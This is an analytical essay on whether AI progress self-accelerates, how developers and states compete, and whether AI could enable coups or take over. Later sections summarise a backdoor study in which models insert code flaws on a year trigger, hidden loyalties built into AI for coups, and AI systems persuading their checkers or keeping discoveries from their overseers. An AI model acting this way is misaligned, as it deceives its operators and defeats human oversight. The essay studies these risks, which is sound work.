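Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.

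They ask by what percentage the pace of improvement rises when efficiency is 1 per cent higher, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing held fixed. This percentage is p in the growth laws above, so progress accelerates without more people or hardware only if p is more than 1. Earlier research put p well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI might differ because more efficient algorithms produce better models, which can help find better algorithms.

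Cunningham and colleagues break this loop into three links. First, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Second, each extra point increases effective research effort by a percentage that nobody has measured directly. Third, they assume that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same percentage rate. They base this on evidence that both have roughly tripled each year.

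The loop sustains itself if each point on the index adds about 15 per cent to research effort. Doubling efficiency then adds 4.5 points, which nearly doubles that effort. If each point adds only 9 per cent, the same 4.5 points raise effort by less than 50 per cent, and progress slows unless the developer adds researchers or computers.

They estimate that productivity rises by about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By April 2026, staff surveyed at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

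Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also requires inputs other than labour, so doubling researchers' productivity less than doubles research output.

Recent gains per point could still be higher than the 9 per cent average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of those last 4 points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

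The threshold is also uncertain. One cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But if research effort had grown tenfold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 32 per cent. Faster growth in effort is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation suggests that AI research is not yet accelerating by itself, but reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse that conclusion.

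### What an acceleration could do to a small lead

Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others become a bottleneck, like the slow experiments described earlier, and progress stalls until AI can improve them too.

AI progress might also accelerate in only some areas. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing faster code, and those are the skills that help improve AI algorithms. A developer could therefore pull far ahead in software and mathematics while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement. Its power over the wider economy would then grow much less than its models' test scores.

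Cunningham and colleagues suggest that fairly small differences in skill between developers could lead to large differences in capability and power. They do not derive this result, because their model follows a single developer. If two developers had the same growth law, the follower would always trail the leader by the same amount of time. The ratio between their capabilities would explode only if the acceleration continued long enough and the follower could not use the leader's discoveries.

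A leader can also pull ahead without a self-sustaining research loop if its better model brings in more money for chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in their theory but have not yet estimated their strength. Estimating it is difficult partly because AI laboratories' spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so a small lead might attract a great deal of money or very little. The laboratories also publish almost nothing about how much of their research budget goes to running AI models, one of the main numbers needed to judge whether the research loop is close to sustaining itself.

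## Competition among AI developers and states

The best AI model rarely stays the best for long. Epoch AI counts 17 models that reached the top of its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, until o1 replaced it, and OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a new leader, so some of the changes are too small to trust. GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.29 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the edition of the index used for this count, but behind it in the edition quoted earlier.

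Other rankings also show a close contest. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Meta ranked third among developers.

Developers of open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, are a little further behind. Customers can use closed models only through the developer or its partners. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, the closed models could handle tasks about three times as long.

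Individual open models can lag by more than the average. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 152.72 in June 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI or Anthropic has more revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Anthropic said its own was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a single source quoted by Reuters. For OpenAI, the Business Times reported over $40 billion in August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September. None of these figures is audited, and the two companies may count revenue differently. The figures are better evidence that a smaller developer can grow very fast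 than that either company is ahead.

### What a better model earns

A developer can serve new customers by running more copies of a model it has already trained, which should favour whoever has the best model. But rivals that catch up can serve new customers just as easily.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. They found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI developers charge for, fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026.

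Suppose a developer charges $10 for work that only its model can do. If competitors then appear and the lowest price for that work falls a thousandfold every two years, the price will be about $1.80 after six months. The developer can keep charging $10 only by offering something better. This is roughly what happened on OpenRouter in 2025, when the average price per token stayed fairly steady because customers kept moving to better models.

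Slightly more capable models sell for modestly higher prices. In Demirer and colleagues' data, each extra point on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is associated with a price about 4 per cent higher, so a model that scores 5 points more costs about 22 per cent more. Closed models cost nearly eight times as much as open models with the same score. Customers of closed models may be paying for abilities the index doesn't measure, or for privacy, support or a familiar name.

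Several companies often host the same open model, and the cheapest host does not take every customer. When a host cut its price by 10 per cent, its sales of that model rose by about 12 per cent, whereas in the earlier example of two firms with unit costs of 98 and 100, the cheaper firm took every sale. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, so the 12 per cent figure reflects more than customers' choices. It also measures only short-run responses.

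Many customers don't need the best model. In December 2025, about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less on the index (scaled from 0 to 1), while the best scored over 0.7. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A leading model's extra capability may hardly improve a translation.

Different developers also lead in different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Many categories, including programming and health, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about what two or three equal sellers would score. The market as a whole was less concentrated.

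### Whether customers switch

Anthropic's share of the tokens on OpenRouter peaked at about half in early 2025. Google's share passed 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI also ranked first for a time after releasing a popular programming model in August. The ten most used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them had existed in February.

That turnover exaggerates how often customers leave a developer. On its release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly any from competitors. Other successful models, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to attract new use without displacing much existing use.

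MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users even though OpenRouter makes switching easy. Testing a new model may be expensive, customers may have built their software around the old one, or the models may differ in ways that matter to them. A company that spends $50,000 a year on a model would save $2,500 a year by switching to a competitor that offers the same quality for 5 per cent less. If adapting and retesting its software costs $5,000, the company would need two years to recover the money, and few leads have lasted nearly that long.

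Rankings among open models seem to change more easily. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of all open-model use on OpenRouter in late 2024, but a year later no open model had more than a quarter. New models sometimes gained a substantial share within weeks. The researchers interpret this as a sign that switching is easy, though they work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both benefit if customers believe that switching is easy.

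AI customers commonly use several models but often rely mainly on one. Among companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure service, the share using more than one in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these companies did over 90 per cent of their work with one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that 35.8 per cent of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in April 2026.

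A customer who relies on one model may still be ready to leave, which limits what the supplier can charge. These figures can't show how many customers are ready to leave. OpenRouter also handles just under 1 per cent of the market for running AI models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It attracts customers who want a choice of models, so switching is probably less common elsewhere.

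### What could still concentrate the market

Leadership in generative AI was concentrated at the end of 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together received 69 per cent of spending on the technology. But by November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

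But newcomers need a lot of money. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the cost of the computing used to train the most advanced models has roughly tripled each year. Suppose customers' payments leave 100 a year for training after other costs, and a competitive model costs 10 to train. The market can support ten developers. If the cost of training triples every year and the money available for it only doubles, the market can support six developers after one year, four after two and two after three. If the money also triples, the market can still support all ten. Korinek and Vipra don't know which will grow faster.

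Limited computing capacity can spread customers among developers, because a leader that lacks the chips to serve everyone has to leave some to its rivals. It can also favour a developer with privileged access to chips, which can outlast a slightly better competitor that has to wait for them. One estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 per cent. Google designs its own AI chips, while many other developers depend on cloud companies that sell competing models.

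Small differences in quality may matter less than which AI is built into the software people already use. Google and Microsoft have added their AI to widely used email and office programs. A rival has to be enough better that people will open another program, and perhaps pay for a second subscription, to use it.

Korinek and Vipra think network effects are weaker for AI than they were for social media, because a ChatGPT user gains little when another person joins. More users do provide more training data, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by Joshua Gans showing that this can favour the laggard if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the one before.

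They are more concerned about developers that use their best models to build the next ones. AI laboratories published their methods fairly freely before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but have since become more secretive. A leader can also use a new model internally before selling it. If it does so for three months, and a rival releases an equally capable model four months after the leader's release, the leader has had that capability for seven months longer than the rival. The difference is only four months if the rival also used its model privately for three months before release. Public rankings can't show how long either developer waits before releasing a model.

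### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can learn from a competitor's model without seeing its weights or code. In *distillation*, it sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't have to discover how its competitor produced good answers.

Buying a model's answers can cost far less than training a large model. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would have cost $20,000. The computing for the final training run of Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million.

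The two figures represent different achievements, because the follower needs a capable model of its own before it can learn much from the answers of the leader's model. It also has to choose useful questions and pay for the additional training. The leader can hide its model's intermediate reasoning, ban suspicious accounts and forbid the practice in its contracts. These measures make copying harder, but the leader still has to give paying customers answers, which a follower could use for training.

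Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This is an accusation by a competitor, and it doesn't show how much those companies' models improved as a result.

Distillation can begin only when the follower gets access to the model. A developer that keeps its best model private prevents this kind of copying but gives up the revenue from selling it. The more the developer depends on sales to pay for its next model, the harder it is to keep the current one private.

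### Hacking and head starts

Hacking is closer to direct conflict than selling translations is, because an attacker and a defender can't both control the same computer. An attacker may use a small advantage to steal data or disable the defender's systems.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and maintainers of widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Early access helps defenders most with shared software, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it.

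Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a set of programs, and each week the defenders repair a tenth of those that remain. They repair 344 flaws with a four-week head start and 815 with a 16-week one. An attacker might still need only one of the remaining 185. Repairs also don't help until users install them, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was.

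By one measure, the selected defenders had only a few weeks with Mythos Preview before a competitor sold a model of roughly similar ability. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to software developers on 23 April. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded as often as Mythos Preview had at first, though a newer version of Mythos Preview may have been better.

Their practical advantage may have lasted longer, because a commercially available model can refuse requests that it would carry out in a test. Open models offer less protection, since users can retrain them not to refuse. If open models were four months behind in hacking, as they were on average in general ability, one comparable to Mythos Preview would have appeared around August. But they could easily be further behind in hacking.

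OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers in September 2026, Axios reported. Such restrictions also give developers some power over who is safe. When a company with access repairs its software, hospitals that use the same software benefit too, but a hospital with an unusual system gets no help unless someone gives its staff access.

### The case for a decisive military lead

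Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a short lead in AI could give a state overwhelming military power. He expects AI systems to automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The leading state could then use that AI to develop weapons much faster than its rivals. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq quickly and with few losses.

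Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer to share AI's benefits with countries that agreed to cooperate. He hoped this could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Epoch AI's scores suggest that the United States leads China by roughly six months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.19 in May 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed six months earlier. If AI made weapons research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. It would match the lead of 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's example only if research became 40 to 60 times as fast.

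New designs also have to become working weapons. Suppose each country needs three years to build a new weapon and train people to use it. A country that finishes the design six months early has the weapon for only six months before its rival does. That could be enough to win a war, but the country would have to attack within those six months or stop its rival from catching up. This delay between design and use makes Aschenbrenner's argument stronger for hacking and other software than for ships or missiles, though he expects AI-run factories and robots to shorten the delay.

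### Nuclear retaliation

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an opponent with a stronger army by convincing it that some of those weapons would survive an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove this protection, for instance by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by intercepting missiles in flight.

The attacker would need to be extraordinarily reliable. In the table, the defender has 200 weapons, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is assumed to be independent of the others.

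| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

An attacker could reach the last row by combining a first strike with missile defences. If the strike destroys 99 per cent of the defender's weapons and the missile defences stop 99 per cent of the rest, only one weapon in 10,000 gets through. However, the two may fail together, for example because they use the same sensors or the defender has a kind of weapon that the attacker doesn't know about. One such failure could leave dozens of weapons intact.

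A leading state might be able to disarm its rival but be too unsure of success to try, because it cannot rehearse the real attack. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one weapon in 1,000 would survive, it would need about 3,000 realistic, independent tests without a failure. It could run simulations, but they would include only the defences it knew about.

The rival can also respond before the leader is ready. It can build more weapons, hide them better or prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack, which increases the danger of an accidental war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a competitor's AI project if they expected it to give that competitor control over them.

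Nuclear weapons protect against conquest better than against lesser threats. Few governments would start a nuclear war over stolen secrets, a damaged power grid or the loss of export markets. A state with better AI could therefore gain a good deal of power without provoking nuclear retaliation.

### Allies and adoption

A leading state also depends on other countries. American developers rely heavily on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Those partners could demand a share of the technology or a say in how the United States uses it. If they feared American domination, they could help America's rivals, although they also rely on American customers and military protection. An alliance can therefore extend the leader's advantage while making it harder to use alone.

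Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither the United States nor China is likely to achieve true dominance in AI. One reason to expect this is that a country can lead in developing models but be slow to make full use of them, as the British navy was with the aircraft carrier.

Suppose one country gets a new AI system a year before another, but the first country's armed forces take five years to adopt it. If the second country's forces take four years, both countries start using it at the same time. If they take three, the second country starts a year earlier.

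This reply is weaker if AI can take over much of the work of adoption, such as writing software, planning supplies and training staff. Past delays came partly from people having to learn new methods and officers resisting them. But a cautious government may require people to approve each step, especially for systems that control weapons.

### Taking power through a government

AI companies have no armies, and governments can regulate them or seize their assets. Company leaders who wanted political power would therefore have good reason to work through a state, which already has soldiers, police and legal authority.

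Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country. The group might include a head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems would remove many of these opportunities to stop a coup.

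Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 agree is about 1 per cent. If AI replaces 18 of them and obeys every order, only the other two have to agree, and the chance rises to 64 per cent, even if the AI fights no better than the commanders it replaced.

Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers that could lead to a coup. Officials could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Someone could secretly build such loyalties into a system, so that it behaved normally until the coup. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that was unusually good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. A company that supplies AI to a government could create any of these dangers, and could create the second without the government knowing.

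*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that hidden behaviour in a model can be hard to remove. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. But the researchers had put it there deliberately, and responding to one simple trigger is much easier than carrying out a coup in changing circumstances without being discovered.

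A company's lead over other AI developers matters here mainly because it affects whether anyone can check its work. If several suppliers have models of similar ability, a government can use one to look for hidden behaviour in another, or divide important tasks between them. Those checks are weaker if one supplier is far ahead or only its staff can inspect its systems. They are also weaker if one company wins an exclusive contract for the whole army, even if it was only slightly better than its competitors.

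Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to powerful capabilities. Governments can also keep enough people in the chain of command for their refusals to matter. These safeguards would be hardest to maintain if the head of state took part in the plot, because that person might have the legal authority to remove them.

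## AI systems compared with humans

In a coup carried out with AI, people still end up in charge. Some writers think AI systems could take control themselves, even if each system were only slightly more capable than a person. Their argument combines five claims:

- AI systems outperform people at tasks that matter for power, such as research, hacking, persuasion and planning.
- Developers can run so many copies that a small advantage per copy becomes a large one in total.
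- The copies act as one side.
- What they want conflicts with what people want.
- People can't respond with AI systems of their own.

If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true when the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 3 per cent. These products don't measure the total risk, because an AI could be dangerous even if some of the claims were false. In Sotala's scenario of biological warfare, for example, the AI's power comes mostly from an edge in one skill, and the number of copies hardly matters.

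### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish how well a system performs from how much it can change the world. An AI might draft better contracts than any lawyer and still have no authority to sign one. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, says the main disagreement is over whether greater capability leads to greater power. People who worry about superintelligence expect that it does, so they focus on keeping control of more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can stop capability from turning into power.

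*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of these limits lie outside the AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A compulsory five-year drug trial, for example, remains a bottleneck however good an AI becomes at designing drugs.

However, people can remove such limits, and companies or states that expect to gain from AI have a reason to do so. Scale can also make a limit less effective. An O'Reilly article says that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on the risks of scale and speed. It points out that when people made each hiring decision, employers rejected qualified women and minority applicants one at a time. Software can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone reviews it.

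In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to ask how much a little more intelligence improves the result of a task. He lists other factors that can hold a task back, including slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and the limits of physics. He expects intelligence to provide ways around many of these obstacles, but only gradually.

### Chess without a knight

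Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest Elo rating reached by a human chess player as 2882 and puts the best engines above 3600. A 718-point difference implies that the engine would score about 98.4 per cent against the best human, counting a draw as half a win. This figure is approximate because engines and people rarely play each other in rated games.

Yet in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, whose rating was far below 2882, beat the engine Komodo 5-1 in a match where Komodo started every game without one of its knights. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight is worth 3 and each side starts with 39. Komodo therefore gave up about 8 per cent of its material, which was enough to outweigh its enormous advantage in skill.

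The handicap needed to cancel an engine's advantage also depends on which engine it is and on the time limit. Developers later trained a version of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play without a knight, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games. Komodo chose its moves as if its opponent would answer perfectly, which is a poor way to recover from a losing position against someone who makes mistakes.

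An AI in conflict with humanity would start without armies, factories or power stations, which is a much larger handicap than starting a chess game a knight down. But a chess player can't recruit the opponent's pieces, build new ones or make several moves while the opponent thinks. Outside chess, a more skilled contestant can gather resources before the conflict begins. The Smerdon match is therefore evidence that skill alone can't overcome a lack of resources in a contest with restrictions like those of chess, and an AI would avoid such a contest if it could.

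### Planning far ahead

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that superior intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They expect AI to excel at work that people can judge as soon as it is done, such as software or a bridge design. A strategy for a company or a country takes years to judge, and its result depends on too many unpredictable people for superior intelligence to help as much.

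Chaos limits how much a forecaster gains from greater accuracy. Suppose a forecast's error doubles every month, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches 1. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.001 can predict about 10 months ahead, and one who starts with an error a thousand times smaller can predict about 20 months ahead. A thousandfold edge in accuracy only doubles the useful range, which is an amplification exponent of 0.1.

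Barak and Edelman support their claim with test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average man. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average but earned a third as much as the chief executives. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

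The same data partly support the opposite view. Heads of larger companies scored higher, at 0.6 standard deviations above average in companies with 25 to 249 employees and 0.4 in those with 10 to 24. Boards also look for experience and connections, so the scores are a poor guide to how useful intelligence would be if everything else were equal. A small advantage in judgement can also be worth a lot in a large organisation, as in Gabaix and Landier's model of executive pay.

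The division between short-term and long-term work is also doubtful. A reader of the essay objected that science depends on long programmes, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many companies, by contrast, plan for the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train models for long tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and if the reward comes only at the end of a long task, a model that often reaches dead ends is rarely rewarded. With a 10 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, it completes a 50-step task 0.5 per cent of the time. This problem shrinks as models improve, because a model with a 1 per cent chance completes the task 61 per cent of the time and has plenty of successes to learn from. Since 2022, reinforcement learning has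 become a standard way to train leading models, although tasks that last years are still far longer than anything in their training.

A contestant with a small edge in each short task may not need to plan far ahead. If it keeps what it wins, it can win overall, like the player in the gambler's ruin who wins 51 per cent of rounds. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore applies best where one early decision fixes the result for years.

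Forecasting tournaments test part of the claim. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, while the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, and newer models may already have done so.

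AI systems that match human forecasters would not necessarily go on to outperform them by much. If an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on it (lower is better). A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. Once both humans and AI systems forecast well, most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves, which neither can remove.

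### Persuasion

AI systems have already overtaken skilled humans at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

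| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

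The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Three times as many claims went with about 1.4 times the persuasive effect, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of roughly 0.3. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

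These results count against Barak and Edelman, who doubted that extra intelligence helps much with manipulating people, which they compared to talking a child out of a toy. The results conflict more strongly with a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But giving a few pence to charity is a small sacrifice, and many donors are glad they made it.

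When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision roughly four and a half months later.

Suppose a campaign holds such conversations with a tenth of all voters, and 2 per cent of those voters switch to it from its opponent and stay. Its share of the vote rises by 0.2 percentage points and its margin by 0.4. That would be enough to decide a very close election, but not most others. The campaign would also have to persuade voters to talk to it for a quarter of an hour, whereas the researchers paid their participants.

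If both campaigns have equally good AI, the developer still has influence, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI could try to persuade the people who check it for faults. Their experiment suggests that, as an easy precaution, those people could limit how much the AI writes and how fast.

### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

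Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, from his debate with Hanson, also bears on whether people would stay in control of AI systems. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', yet people now decide whether chimpanzees survive. Bostrom makes the same point with gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If AI systems gained a similar advantage over people, human survival might depend on those systems' goals.

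Paul Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for what made humans powerful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains that, in his view, human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so he expects usefulness to improve steadily instead of in one jump.

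A simple model shows how a small improvement in passing on knowledge could have had such a large effect. Suppose each generation discovers one new technique and learns a fraction f of what its parents knew. The stock of knowledge then settles at 1/(1 − f) techniques.

| Share of knowledge passed on | Techniques known in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |

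In this model, passing on 99 per cent of techniques instead of 98 per cent doubles the stock, while being 5 per cent better at discovering them increases it by only 5 per cent. Humans could therefore have become far more powerful than chimpanzees with only a modest edge in individual intelligence, as long as they lost much less of what they learned.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in capability.) Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Culture greatly reduced that loss in humans. Developers can already save and copy everything a model learns in training, so AI has no similar loss to remove.

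That reply assumes that developers improve the abilities that matter for power. They mostly aim for good test results and satisfied customers, which may depend on different abilities. An ability that nobody was trying to improve, such as working together in large numbers, could get better without anyone noticing.

Like Hanson, Katja Grace questions in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) whether human success comes from individual intelligence, since people rely on shared knowledge, tools and institutions. Barak and Edelman similarly point out that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was smarter. An AI would have to outdo a whole society and its machines, not just one person.

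However, AI systems can learn from the same books, papers and software as people, so they don't have to build a culture from nothing. They might also share new discoveries among themselves faster than people can. People would then fall behind, like the tenth party in the earlier example when the other nine shared their improvements, but only if the AI systems could keep their discoveries from the people who run them.

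### How many copies could run

Training an AI model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky estimates how many in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that the first AI able to do almost anything a remote worker can do takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 320 million years), or about 320 million copies for a year.

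That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find more efficient ways to run, which could raise their number to billions.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies that can run for a year |
|---|---|---|
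| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^30 | 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| 10^29 | 10^16 | 320,000 |

Both of Karnofsky's figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives wide ranges for them. His figure for the computing needed to run a copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. He chose values that fit an AI arriving around 2036, and notes that her central assumptions would give even more copies. But today's models often do better when they reason at length before answering, which takes more computing. If a copy needs 100 times as much computing to match a good human worker, the number of copies falls from 320 million to 3.2 million.

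Fewer copies of an AI system could still do a lot of work if each ran much faster than a human. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful model by about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as 50 million people. He adds that the copies may not be able to use all that speed, because the physical world or the software they work with may respond too slowly.

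Identical copies may also be less useful than the same number of different people. Suppose a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. A hundred researchers who think independently are almost certain to solve it, but a hundred copies that think alike still have a 10 per cent chance. Developers can vary the copies' instructions, so the real figure is in between.

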